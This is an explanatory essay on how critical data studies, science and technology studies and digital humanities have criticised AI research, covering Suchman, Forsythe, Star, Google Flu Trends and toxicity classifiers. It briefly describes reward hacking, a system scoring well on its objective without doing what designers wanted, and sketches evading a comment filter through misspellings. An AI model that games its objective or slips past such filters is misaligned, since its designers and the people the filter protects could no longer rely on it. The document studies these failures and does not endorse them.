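# Critical data studies, science and technology studies and digital humanities as critics of AI research, responsible AI and alignment

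## The three traditions and the research they criticise

Critical data studies, science and technology studies (STS) and digital humanities are academic fields that examine, among other things, how people make datasets, categories and computer models, and what social assumptions go into them. Critical data studies examines who makes data, how and why they make it, and what power the data give. STS is the social study of how scientific knowledge and technical systems develop and gain acceptance. Digital humanities covers humanities research that uses computation and research that studies computation with humanities methods. Scholars from these traditions have written about artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1980s, at first about its laboratories and later about its data, companies and tests. Their criticism extends to two communities within AI research that themselves work on preventing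 harm, responsible AI and AI safety.

### What the critics look at

Much of the criticism concerns a few technical objects, including datasets and labels. A dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs or comments, that researchers use to train or test a computer program. A label is the answer that someone has given to an example. Raley and Rhee (2023), in *Critical AI*, illustrate both with the work of the artist Anna Ridler, who took thousands of photographs of tulips over three months in the Netherlands and labelled them by hand: dead, blooming, some stripes, no stripes. The labels record her own impressions rather than botanical categories. Ridler then used the photographs to train a program that generates pictures of tulips that never grew. ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in machine vision, was also labelled by people, but they were anonymous workers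 from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk.

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. A language model learns patterns from a very large body of text and writes by predicting sequences of words. Klein, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* that human preferences and feedback also shape what it writes. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models.

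### How each tradition works

Critical data studies is the youngest of the three traditions; the geographers Craig Dalton and Jim Thatcher named it in 2014. According to Kitchin (2025), in *Critical Data Studies*, it set out to replace the view that data are neutral measures and the building blocks of knowledge. Researchers who held this view asked only about the data's quality or access, if they examined the data at all. Kitchin and Lauriault (2018), in *Toward Critical Data Studies*, object that data do not exist until somebody generates them, which requires choosing categories, scales and procedures. Their example is a census. Many parties negotiate its questions and argue over its cost, laws govern how officials run and report it, a large workforce delivers it, and businesses grow up around the results. A census is therefore a sociotechnical system, meaning a technical artefact together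 with the people, rules and institutions that make it work.

The categories also affect the people in them. Kitchin and Lauriault take this idea from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who called it the looping effect. Experts sort people into a class, the people begin to identify with it, and institutions organise their work around it. The knowledge those institutions produce then supports the same classification, or a slightly altered one, and the process repeats. Some people resist, as when Germans boycotted their census in the 1980s and campaigners in New Zealand wanted officials to accept "New Zealander" as an ethnicity in place of "New Zealand European".

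Most methods in the field are qualitative. For the study of algorithms, Kitchin lists interviews with programmers and ethnography, here the long first-hand observation of a team writing code. Researchers also read the source code where they can get it, or feed made-up data into a closed system and infer its rules from the output. These last two methods can form part of an audit, a systematic examination of a dataset or system for errors and harms, by outsiders or by the organisation itself. A finding can be a choice that a score conceals, together with an account of what depends on that choice. For example, governments use deprivation indices, which combine figures on income, employment, education, health, crime and housing into one score per area, usually with more weight on income and employment. Kitchin notes that changing the weights can radically reorder the areas, and where officials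 target aid by the index, the weights help decide which places get money.

STS is older and less unified. *What is STS?*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes two streams of work. In one, scholars study how science operates, including what makes a fact credible and how new disciplines emerge. In the other, they study consequences and control, including who should take part in decisions about technology and how societies should measure risks and set safety standards. Sheila Jasanoff (2016), in *The Floating Ampersand*, sees the same division in the abbreviation, which has stood for both "science and technology studies" and "science, technology and society".

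The two streams developed different methods. At Cornell University, Dorothy Nelkin made the case study of a public controversy the standard American form. Nelkin's 1979 collection has chapters on nuclear waste, car air bags and vinyl chloride in the workplace. According to Jasanoff, case after case showed that people's place in society affected what they saw in the same observations, and that those with more power to shape the general view typically won. Jasanoff describes these studies as a weak form of constructivism, which took a common reality for granted and looked at how social position affects what counts as fact in public. Calling a fact "socially constructed" in this sense does not mean it is untrue. European scholars went into laboratories as ethnographers and watched how scientists come to agree that something is a fact. A typical STS study opens a "black box", a device or fact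 that people use without looking inside, and shows how it came to be that way.

Some digital humanities scholars use computing to investigate traditional humanities questions, and others ask such questions about computing. Kathleen Fitzpatrick's *What DH Means to Me* takes this definition from a 16-year-old blog post and mostly stands by it. The second group's characteristic method is close reading, the detailed interpretation of a single work in its context. Klein and colleagues explain what this takes with *Constab Ballads*, a 1912 book by the Jamaican-American poet Claude McKay. A scholar has to learn McKay's written version of a historical Jamaican dialect, know Caribbean history and American literature, and understand how the book was originally printed and later encoded for the web. Scholars can also read a dataset or a language model this way. Klein and colleagues say that close reading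 very rarely leads to a simple conclusion, but gives the scholar a deeper understanding of a large question and sometimes a theory. Such a finding is harder to check than an error rate, because a reader has to go back to the object and judge whether it supports the interpretation.

The computational side of digital humanities includes distant reading, in which software looks for patterns across more texts than anyone could read closely. *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research* (Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren, 2024) applies this method to critical research on AI. Ericson and colleagues found 1,212 items in a database search and narrowed them by hand to 300 full articles, about 2.6 million words. Software then grouped the articles by their use of words. Words about social class appeared mostly in a distinct group of articles, while race and gender came up more broadly. However, the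 sample depends on the kind of choice that critics look for in other people's datasets. The search terms included "capitalis*", "feminis*" and "*racis*", and Ericson and colleagues concede that this makes the sample somewhat circular.

The three traditions overlap, and many of their members now call their work critical AI or critical AI studies. Raley and Rhee describe a field that combines explanation with critique and expects its members to work directly with the technology. Researchers have not agreed on what the field's name covers. For a conference panel in September 2026, Schjøtt, Thylstrup and Ravn asked contributors what "critical" refers to in that name. The methods they listed for the field included laboratory ethnographies, maps of controversies, critical readings of computer science papers and histories of particular techniques.

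### What "critique" means

In *What is Critique?* (2001), an essay on Michel Foucault, the philosopher Judith Butler argues that the critic's main task is to reveal the framework by which people judge a thing good or bad, before giving any verdict on the thing itself. This differs from the ordinary sense of criticism, which is finding fault. Someone looking for faults in the deprivation index might find an arithmetic error, whereas a critic in Butler's sense would show that, even if the arithmetic is perfect, a ranking that looks given may depend on weights that somebody chose and could have chosen differently.

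An old objection from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas is that critique can unsettle a hierarchy or an assumption but cannot tell people which direction to move in, because for that they need norms they can defend. Butler replies that the question "what are we to do?" already assumes who "we" are and which actions are possible, and that these assumptions need examination too. That is fair, but it does not resolve much of the difficulty. Showing that somebody chose a category does not show that they chose badly, and an engineer who has to release a system next month still needs a category. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, report a similar complaint in engineering, that calls for justice or inclusivity may be too vague to guide the design or training of a model.

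### Responsible AI, AI safety and alignment

Responsible AI is research and company practice on the fairness, accountability and transparency of AI systems; many sources call the research side AI ethics. People in the field measure bias in data and models, work out who should answer for a harm, and try to make automated decisions intelligible to the people they affect. They ask whose interests a system serves and who is harmed when it fails. Roytburg and Miller trace the community's roots partly to STS and critical theory, so it already has ties to the three traditions. But the humanities have only a small place in it. Klein and colleagues cite a review of FAccT, the community's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, in which 11 per cent of the papers were classed as philosophy and no other humanities discipline had its own category.

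AI safety is research on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control of AI systems, especially highly capable ones. Alignment is the part that tries to make a system's behaviour match intended goals or values. Safety researchers ask whether a system will do what its designers meant, including in conditions they did not foresee, and whether people can stop or correct it if it does not. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda from 2016, turned philosophers' worries about superintelligent machines into five technical problems. These include reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what the designers wanted, and robustness when the inputs change.

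The boundary of AI safety is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that the field should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, which would bring in work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They find that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, yet often speak and act as though the field dealt only with catastrophes from future systems or were a branch of safety engineering. A good argument for the wide definition is that it lets people judge each effort by the harm it could prevent. But it describes the field as Harding and Kirk-Giannini would like it to be, and the narrower usage is the one most of the critics have encountered.

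The two communities also explain the same failure differently. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often attribute it to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers see a social and technical system that reproduces historical inequalities, and ask whose values the objective represented. Roytburg and Miller consider the two views complementary, but 83.1 per cent of the co-authorship ties they measured are between researchers in the same community.

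### One classifier, two sets of questions

Suppose a news site wants software that flags "toxic" comments. Its managers write a short rule that a comment is toxic if it insults or threatens somebody. Three paid workers read each of 100,000 old comments, and the majority vote becomes the label. Engineers train a classifier on 90,000 of the comments and keep the other 10,000 as a benchmark. The classifier agrees with the workers' labels on 95 per cent of the benchmark comments.

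A safety researcher asks whether the classifier does what the rule specified. It may have learned to detect swear words, which often accompany insults, in which case it will allow a polite threat and flag friendly swearing. The researcher also writes a threat model, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain as a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and then tries to evade the classifier by misspelling the insults, putting full stops between the letters, or hiding a threat in a quotation. New slang will test the classifier again next year, even if nobody is trying to evade it.

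A critic first asks who decided that toxicity means insults and threats, whether they had readers or advertisers in mind, and who the three workers were. If two of them took a joke between friends for an insult and the third recognised it as a joke, the dataset records only the label "toxic". The critic also asks how the 500 errors in 10,000 comments are distributed. Suppose that 1,000 of the test comments come from speakers of a minority dialect, and that the classifier gets 200 of those wrong, against 300 of the remaining 9,000. The error rate is then 20 per cent for the dialect speakers and a little over 3 per cent for everybody else, but the headline figure shows neither rate. Kitchin gives a smaller example of the same problem, in which scores of 95, 90, 10 and 5 have an average of 50, which nobody scored. The kind of error also matters, because flagging a harmless comment silences its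 writer, while missing a threat harms the person it targets.

A system can satisfy either of these people and fail the other. The engineers might harden the filter until no misspelling gets past it, but then dialect speakers who had learned to respell harmless words could no longer avoid being flagged. A definition that every group of readers helped to write protects nobody if a stray full stop defeats the software. Each inquiry also produces evidence that the other can use. Comments on which the three workers disagree show where the rule is ambiguous, which a safety researcher would call a fault in the specification. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that some notions of discrimination depend on how an algorithm reaches its decisions as well as on what it decides. Safety researchers study the inner workings of models to predict their behaviour, and a critic who suspects discrimination can use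 the same results.

However, the benchmark cannot test whether the definition of toxicity is good, because its answers come from the same workers applying the same rule. More test comments of the same kind would not help. Somebody has to decide what the site should count as toxic, and others may dispute their right to do so.

Critics and AI researchers have dealt with each other for some forty years. That history leaves two questions: which of the critics' claims have held up, and what the critics' contact with responsible AI and alignment has changed.

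## 1980–1999: Social scientists study AI laboratories and classification systems

In the 1980s most AI programs followed instructions that people had written by hand. A planning program took a goal and worked out a sequence of steps to reach it. An expert system applied rules, often hundreds, that its builders had compiled from interviews with a specialist such as a physician. The programs therefore contained a theory of how people act and a theory of what experts know. Several anthropologists and sociologists who studied this work thought both theories were wrong.

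### Suchman's photocopier

The best-known study began at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in California, where Lucy Suchman was doing doctoral research in anthropology. Suchman (1985) reported it in *Plans and Situated Actions*, which became a book in 1987. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, calls the book a landmark among principled challenges to AI and cognitive science. Suchman examined a large photocopier with a built-in "expert help system". Users answered on-screen questions about their original and the copies they wanted, and the program chose a matching plan and displayed its steps one at a time. When sensors detected a change, such as an opened cover or paper placed in a tray, the program displayed the next instruction.

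Suchman filmed first-time users of the system, some of them working in pairs. Partners told each other what they thought was going on, so the tapes recorded their reasoning without an interviewer having to ask for it. She wrote out the sessions in four columns: what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, what they did that it could, what the machine did in response, and the designers' reason for that response. Only the events in the middle two columns were available to both the users and the machine.

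In one session, two people wanted four copies of a document several pages long. They apparently did not read the instruction to load all the pages together, and they put in only the first, as they would have with earlier copiers, which took one page at a time. The sensor detected paper in the feeder, so the screen moved on to the start button. They pressed it and got four copies of page one. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked. Anybody who knew the machine would have caught the mistake from that question, but the program had no access to speech. The screen showed that the copies were ready, which the users took as confirmation. One of them replaced page one with page two to start the next round, but the program was still finishing the first job and required an empty feeder. It displayed an instruction to remove the original. The users thought they had already done so, and the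 copying stopped.

The same design worked well at other times. The program checked its steps from last to first and skipped whatever was already done. When another pair repeated a job with a small change, the program went straight to the start button, although it had no record of their first attempt. Suchman concluded that the program's insensitivity to circumstances both made it work and limited it.

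Suchman's larger conclusion is that a plan is a resource for action and does not determine it. She compares instructions to a shopping list, which gives the outcome of a shopping trip but leaves out how to find things or choose between brands. Plans are vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances in which people will use them. AI researchers treated this vagueness as a defect and tried to repair it with more detail. Suchman thought it suited plans to their purpose, because people consult a plan, respond to what they find, and afterwards use the plan to explain what they did. In a later interview quoted in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, she says that plans are useful in all sorts of ways, but that a plan "doesn't literally get you from here to there".

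A few sessions with one machine cannot show how common such breakdowns are. Suchman also concedes that a designer could easily add a test for a single page in the feeder, and an engineer might say the same about every breakdown she recorded. She replies that observers learned from the users' talk what they intended, and that some versions of the problem will be harder to test for than this one. Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, and Alonso Vera objected in 1993 that programs built on symbols could also respond to circumstances, so the failure of one design did not refute the approach. That limited point seems right, but the study still changed how people design systems. Anderson, writing about ethnography and system design, credits it more than any other study with showing what fieldwork could offer designers.

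### What the builders of expert systems left out

Diana Forsythe, also an anthropologist, studied the people who built the programs. At Stanford she worked with Bruce Buchanan, a pioneer of expert systems. *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (Forsythe and Buchanan, 1989) described pitfalls in how engineers interviewed experts, some in their technique and some in their idea of the task. Engineers spoke of "extracting" knowledge. They typically questioned one specialist, turned the answers into if-then rules, tried the program on some cases, and went back for more rules where it failed. The builders of one medical system knew that the physician knew more than the program did, but they assumed that the rest of the physician's knowledge was simply more rules.

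This procedure left out what experts do but cannot put into words, and what they know only through working with colleagues. Engineers might have noticed some of this by watching the experts work, but they relied mostly on interviews. Forsythe's *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) found a similar omission in the engineers' accounts of their own jobs. They counted writing programs as work but tended to leave out the meetings, correspondence and computer maintenance that also filled their days. Forsythe connected these omissions with a weakness of expert systems, which did well on the kinds of cases the engineers had prepared for and failed abruptly on others. Engineers called this falling off the "knowledge cliff". They considered it a purely technical problem, while Forsythe thought their assumptions about work and knowledge helped cause it.

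In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a course paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Roy replies that the narrow idea of knowledge came from the formal languages in which the engineers had to write. This may well be true, but it gives a different reason for the omissions rather than showing that there were none. Forsythe's account of the cliff is less well supported than her account of what the builders ignored. Testing it would have required building the same system twice, with and without an ethnographer's help.

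Designers took up ethnography in the 1990s, often without training in it. In *It's Just a Matter of Common Sense*, Forsythe (1999) argues that the results were likely to be superficial because much of an ethnographer's work is invisible to people outside the discipline. She had earlier made nearly the same complaint about how engineers treated experts.

### Agre, Star and the AI researchers

As a doctoral student at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s, Philip Agre sought out critics of AI, including Suchman and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He later became a social scientist, and in 1997 he explained why AI researchers found it so hard to understand these critics. One reason was that the field's main words had two meanings. "Planning" referred to a particular kind of program, but researchers also used it for any orderly behaviour. When somebody told them that people do not live by executing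 plans, they heard the absurd claim that human behaviour has no order. Researchers also expected a critic to build a program that worked better. If the critic did, they could call that program planning too, and therefore nothing new. Agre himself had learned to read everything as the specification of a mechanism, and philosophy made no sense to him until he stopped doing so.

Agre and a fellow student, David Chapman, tried to meet the demand for a working program. Agre had filled notebooks with small incidents from daily life, such as cutlery sliding towards the waste disposal unit while he washed the dishes, to see how people get through routines without planning them. Chapman then wrote Pengi, with some help from Agre. The program played a video game by working out at every moment what to do next. Other researchers cited Pengi widely, but Agre came to think that it repeated an old confusion.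 Pengi had a view of the whole game from above, which people don't have of their surroundings in daily life. Programs of this type became an accepted approach within AI, and Agre suspected this was partly because they suited the military's new interest in autonomous battlefield robots.

By then Agre had given up on a revolution and argued for what he called a critical technical practice. Mateas (2003), in *Reflective HCI Workshop*, describes this as technical work that questions its own philosophical and cultural foundations to open up new technical possibilities. According to Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, Agre saw AI as mathematised philosophy, shaped by metaphors and assumptions that have a history. In practice, a researcher who thinks an assumption is false should first work out what trouble it ought to cause in a running system, and then look for that trouble. If the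 trouble is there, it suggests where to go next. If not, the researcher should ask whether something has hidden it. That last step is risky, because a determined critic can always suppose that the trouble is well hidden. But the first step gives engineers a prediction they can check, which most outside critics did not offer.

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star had an easier time with AI researchers. Some of them were working on distributed AI, which divides a problem among several programs, and wanted to know how people with different knowledge and aims cooperate. Star discussed the question with Carl Hewitt of MIT and others, and looked for answers in the history of science. With the philosopher James Griesemer, she studied the early years of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Its director wanted evidence about evolution, amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of California's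 wildlife, and trappers wanted to be paid. They could work together because they all handled the same specimens and filled in the same standard forms. A trapper could record where he had caught an animal without having a view on evolution. Star called such things boundary objects. They are flexible enough to serve each group's purposes, yet stable enough for all the groups to recognise them as the same thing.

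Star published the idea of the boundary object in 1989, in both a volume on distributed AI and an STS journal. AI researchers were evidently able to listen to a sociologist when she was answering a question they had raised. In the AI volume she also proposed a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. A system would pass her "Durkheim test", named after the sociologist Émile Durkheim, if a community could adopt it, use it and adapt it to their own work. The test did not catch on, but the boundary object became one of the most widely used concepts in STS.

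### Politics and bias in designs and categories

Other scholars studied technology in general and asked who gains and who loses from a design. In his essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that a technical arrangement can settle a question of power. His famous example is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Relying on a biography of the planner Robert Moses, Winner wrote that Moses had them built low to keep out buses and the poor and Black people who would have ridden them to the beach.

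In 1999 the sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed Winner's story about the low bridges on Moses's parkways. The law barred buses from the parkways, other American parkways also had low bridges, and buses could reach the beach by other roads. Any effect the bridges had also depended on the rules and roads around them. The historian Thomas Campanella later measured the bridges on one of Moses's parkways and found them lower than those on comparable roads, so Moses's intentions are still open to argument. Winner had a better example in the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed. It was too expensive for small farms, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Nobody had plotted against the small growers, and this version of Winner's argument survives Joerges's rebuttal because it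 doesn't depend on a secret motive.

Geoffrey Bowker and Star asked similar questions about categories in *Sorting Things Out* (1999). One of their cases is racial classification in apartheid South Africa. A 1950 law assigned everyone to a race, which determined where they could live and whom they could marry. It defined white people by their appearance and by general acceptance, two tests that could contradict each other. Someone who looked white but whom others accepted as "Coloured" did not count as white. "Coloured" was a residual category for anyone who was neither white nor "native".

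Sandra Laing had white parents but darker skin and tightly curled hair. In 1966 her school expelled her and officials reclassified her as Coloured. Her parents fought the decision. The government then changed the law to give weight to descent, and in 1967 officials classified her as white again, though white neighbours continued to avoid her. Bowker and Star use the word "torque" for the strain on people whose lives conflict with their official categories. The register listed only one race per person and left out the judgements and appeals behind it.

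For computer systems, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave the most usable scheme in "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996). They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Both conditions matter: random errors are not systematic, and refusing credit to people who never repay it is not unfair. They distinguish three kinds of bias by origin:

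- Preexisting bias comes from society or from the designers' own attitudes.
- Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from design choices made to cope with them. If a travel agent's screen has room for only a few flights, airlines that the sorting rule puts on the second screen lose bookings.
- Emergent bias appears in use, when knowledge, users or society change. The program that matched American medical graduates with hospitals dated from the 1950s, when few couples applied together, and it served couples badly once there were more of them.

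### Which arguments reach systems that learn from data

Systems that learn from examples, without hand-written rules, have since replaced most expert systems. The program adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs fit the examples, and it can pick up patterns that no expert could state. Forsythe's objection to extracting knowledge through interviews therefore does not apply directly to these systems. She was right that rules from interviews left out much of what experts know, but that does not mean a machine can never acquire it. AI researchers gave up hand-written rules largely because learned systems did better on shared tests, and Agre thought the field relied too heavily on this kind of argument.

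Today, a language model that received the users' conversation in Suchman's case could probably work out from "So it made four of the first?" that they had loaded one page of several. Her description of the failure still applies wherever a system checks only part of what matters. The single page in the feeder met the sensor's condition, but the users understood the situation differently from the designers. Reward hacking is a similar failure in learned systems, although Suchman's users met the condition by mistake.

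The arguments about categories apply to machine learning with the least change. A classifier needs a list of labels before it can learn anything, and Bowker and Star's question about who drew up the list recurs in later histories of ImageNet, where the labels are for pictures. Friedman and Nissenbaum's three kinds of bias still apply, but preexisting bias can now enter through the training examples without anybody writing it down, and there is no single faulty rule to find and delete. Forsythe's method has outlasted the systems she studied, and ethnographers have recently used it on AI safety researchers.

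In *Artificial Experts* (1990), the sociologist Harry Collins argued that knowledge belongs to communities, that people acquire it by growing up and working in them, and that machines look competent because the people around them make up for what they lack. In 2018 he still held that no computer would be fluent in a natural language, pass a demanding Turing test and have full human-like intelligence unless it was embedded in normal human society. Language models have since become fluent without being embedded in this way, and Collins has had to revise his position. Writing in the journal *AI & Society* after the arrival of ChatGPT, he accepts that they handle language startlingly well and can keep up with changing knowledge by learning from the internet. He now argues that people and language models differ in their upbringing, because children acquire a moral sense from the people who raise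 them, whereas companies train a model on text first and try to correct its conduct afterwards.

Collins's evidence is that the models produce fabrications as fluently as facts. This is weak support for a claim about upbringing, since well-brought-up people also bluff. He allows that future systems might acquire an equivalent of childhood through speech and vision. He also warns that people should watch who does the correcting, which does not depend on whether he is right about childhood.

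## 2000–2016: Digital humanities, big data and the start of critical data studies

Suchman and Forsythe studied computer systems that other people built. Around 2000, humanities scholars began making large datasets of their own, so they had to decide what to count and how to categorize it, and they soon disagreed about these choices. Meanwhile, social scientists were raising doubts about "big data", and by 2014 the two discussions had led to a named field, critical data studies.

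### Distant reading and its critics

The literary historian Franco Moretti introduced the term "distant reading" in 2000. Literary scholars usually study a small number of famous books. Moretti pointed out that even 200 nineteenth-century British novels would be less than 1 per cent of those published, and that nobody could read the rest. At first distant reading meant combining other scholars' findings, without a computer, but he later did his own counts. In a study of 7,000 titles of British novels from 1740 to 1850, he found that titles became much shorter, and he connected this with a growing market in which a title had to catch a buyer's eye. The count shows that titles shrank, but explaining why requires a theory of how books and markets affect each other.

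In *Where Is Cultural Criticism in the Digital Humanities?* (2012), the literary scholar Alan Liu complained that most of his colleagues had no such theory. They argued over how to encode a text but rarely asked how their databases related to politics or the economy. Even surveillance and copyright got little attention at conferences and in journals. Liu based these claims on his own acquaintance with the field. He did not blame counting for the problem, and cited Moretti, who drew on Marxist sociology, as someone who could combine it with cultural criticism. He warned that digital humanists who could not do both would remain servants to the rest of the humanities. A year later Liu (2013) welcomed a reply by Stephen Ramsay, who wanted digital humanities and cultural criticism to question and change each other, without either serving as the standard for the other.

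In 2011, Johanna Drucker objected to how humanists used charts. "Data" is Latin for things given, and Drucker argued that scholars should think of them as "capta", things taken. Before anyone can chart the number of novels published each year, somebody has to decide what a novel is, what counts as publication and which year to assign each novel to. The finished chart hides these decisions. Drucker acknowledged that statisticians know this, but she complained that humanists had borrowed statistical charts and forgotten their own habits of doubt. She wanted new kinds of chart, with uneven scales, broken lines and blurred edges, to show that somebody had interpreted the evidence.

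Lavin (2021), in *Why Digital Humanists Should Emphasize Situated Data over Capta*, accepts much of this but wants to keep the word "data". Its history in English includes editions of Euclid's *Data*, and in geometry a "given" is something that a problem allows one to assume, so the word need not suggest that facts exist without anyone collecting them. Lavin prefers "situated data", partly because the term makes it easier to talk to other disciplines. He seems to have won on vocabulary, since few digital humanists write "capta" even when they agree with Drucker. A more practical problem with Drucker's charts is that a reader can check an uneven scale only if the designer states the rule behind it, and a sentence under an ordinary chart might then work as well.

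### James Hemings in Jefferson's papers

Lauren Klein's article *The Image of Absence* (2013) examines what an archive leaves out through the case of James Hemings, an enslaved man whom Thomas Jefferson took to Paris in the 1780s and had trained as a chef. In 1793 Jefferson agreed to free Hemings once he had taught a replacement to cook, and Hemings became free in 1796. In *How We Know What We Know*, a talk on the project, Klein reports that a search for "James Hemings" in one digital archive of Jefferson's papers returned no results.

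Jefferson's letters mention James Hemings, but usually as James, Jamie, Jimmy or, in France, Gimmé. Klein tried to find him with a named entity recogniser, a program that picks out the names in a text. As she explains in *Social Network Analysis and Visualization in 'The Papers of Thomas Jefferson'* (2012), letter writers mostly gave enslaved people a first name only, and the papers contain many Jameses, so she had to go through the results by hand to work out who was who. A newer digital edition helped because its editors had identified some of the people in notes. But the editors had been working since 1950 and had only reached 1801, 25 years before Jefferson's death. What the software could find therefore depended on what Jefferson's circle wrote down, which letters survived, and how far the editors had got.

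Klein drew two diagrams from the letters that mention the Hemings family. The first connects the people who wrote to each other, with thicker lines for more letters. In this distant view, one thick line runs from Jefferson to William Evans, an innkeeper near Baltimore who was not a close friend. It represents a few letters from 1801 that deserved a close reading. In them, Jefferson asked Evans to tell "my former servant James" that he would be glad to receive him. James Hemings's answer survives only in Evans's report. In November Evans confirmed that Hemings had killed himself.

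The second diagram shows which people appear in the same letters. Thick lines connect Jefferson with the people he enslaved, which Klein takes as a sign of how much he relied on them. This is weaker evidence because she had selected letters that mention the Hemingses, so enslaved people were bound to appear often. A fair test would need a sample of all his letters. She also dropped about a hundred names that occurred only once, to fit the diagram on a screen, and these may have included the people about whom the archive holds least. Klein says that the diagram cannot show what anyone said or how they lived. In the 2013 article, she contrasts her diagrams with Jefferson's own charts and tables to question the habit of treating what is visible as all there is to know.

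*The Power of Absence* (2024) extends the idea to algorithms that help decide on loans, medical treatment or the risk of reoffending. It argues that bias in these algorithms "cannot be dismissed or corrected away", because the historical records they rely on leave out so many lives. The Hemings case only partly supports this. No correction will recover his conversations, but the editors' notes, which took decades of work, did recover letters that a search had missed.

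### Six provocations and a flu forecast

In 2008 Chris Anderson, the editor of the magazine *Wired*, announced that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves". danah boyd and Kate Crawford, both then at Microsoft Research, disagreed. *Critical Questions for Big Data* (boyd and Crawford, 2012) sets out six "provocations", a format that Klein and colleagues have since borrowed for generative AI:

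1. Big data changes the definition of knowledge. Twitter and Facebook were hard to search for older posts, so researchers studied the present.
2. Claims to objectivity and accuracy are misleading. Somebody decides which variables to keep, and a large enough dataset will always contain patterns that mean nothing. One analyst found a strong correlation between the American stock market and butter production in Bangladesh.
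3. Bigger data are not always better data. Twitter users are not a sample of humanity, and most researchers received 10 per cent or 1 per cent of public tweets without knowing how Twitter had picked them.
4. Data lose their meaning out of context. Phone records may show that people spend more time with colleagues than with their spouses, but not that the colleagues matter more to them.
5. Data can be accessible without being ethical to use. Harvard researchers collected 1,700 students' Facebook profiles without their knowledge and released them as anonymous, and others soon identified parts of the dataset.
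6. Limited access creates new divides. Companies choose who sees their data, and researchers who depend on a company may avoid questions it dislikes.

Google Flu Trends is a good test of most of these. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Official figures took a week or more to appear, and Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, proposed to detect outbreaks sooner from people's Google searches. They compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 official figures and kept the 45 terms that together fitted best. With so many terms and so few figures, some will match by chance. Searches about high-school basketball matched well because the basketball season falls in winter, and the engineers had to leave them out. The system then missed the 2009 swine flu, which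 spread outside the winter flu season, and Google revised it.

In 2014 the political scientist David Lazer and three colleagues published the best-known account of Google Flu Trends' later performance. From August 2011 to September 2013, Google's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and at one point in the 2012–13 season they were more than double the official figure. Lazer and his colleagues found that the average error, ignoring direction, was 0.486 for Google Flu Trends, 0.311 for a simple projection from official figures that were already out of date, and 0.232 for the two combined. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, found that even repeating the most recent official figure was more accurate than Google Flu Trends.

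Lazer's group suspected that Google had caused much of the error by improving its search engine. From 2011 the search engine suggested related searches, including some for flu treatments, so these searches could increase even if no more people fell ill. Citing boyd and Crawford, the group warned that having a lot of data does not remove the need for construct validity, which is how well a measurement captures the concept it is meant to capture.

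Google Flu Trends failed less completely than its reputation suggests. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) point out that the official figures took weeks to become final, so health officials had only provisional ones to act on. Outside the 2012–13 season, Google's mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was about 2.5 times that of the provisional figures. A correction based on the previous three weeks reduced Google's error by 44 per cent overall and by 80 per cent in 2012–13, making its estimates more accurate than the provisional figures.

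The Google Flu Trends case supports boyd and Crawford's points about size, context and access. On access, Google never published its 45 search terms, so outsiders could not repeat the work. The case does not test their point about consent. It is also not a reason to discard such data, since the best estimates used them.

### Critical data studies gets a name

Lisa Gitelman's collection *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013) took its title from a remark by Geoffrey Bowker, who added that "data should be cooked with care". Its chapters are mostly historical. In one, Ellen Gruber Garvey describes how American abolitionists in the 1830s cut advertisements for runaway slaves out of Southern newspapers. The owners had described scars and brands so that readers could recognise the fugitives, and the abolitionists collected these descriptions in a book as evidence of cruelty.

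A year later Craig Dalton and Jim Thatcher asked what a "critical data studies" would look like and answered in seven points. Several overlap with boyd and Crawford's, but Dalton and Thatcher also called for "counter-data", which people collect to challenge figures from governments and companies. Rob Kitchin and Tracey Lauriault supplied the field's main concept, the data assemblage. It covers everything that makes a dataset possible and keeps it in use, from the laws, workforce and markets in their census example to ideas and working habits. In 2016 Andrew Iliadis and Federica Russo made the concept central to their introduction to a special issue of *Big Data & Society*. Jacob Metcalf and Crawford wrote about the human subjects of big data research for the same issue.

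The official flu figures, which were the benchmark for Google's estimates, show how the concept works. The American definition of flu-like illness is a temperature above 100°F with a cough or sore throat. According to Kandula and Shaman, nearly 3,000 healthcare providers count such patients every week and report to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal agency, which weights the figures by population and publishes them the following Friday. Some providers report late, so the agency keeps revising the figures. People with mild symptoms stay at home, and in the United States the cost of a visit also influences who goes to a doctor. The figures therefore reflect access to care and prompt reporting as well as illness. In the federal health region that includes California, the provisional figures were about as inaccurate as Google's. But Kandula and Shaman found this by ordinary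 epidemiology, without mentioning assemblages. The concept is most useful as a checklist of places to look, and it does not predict which will matter.

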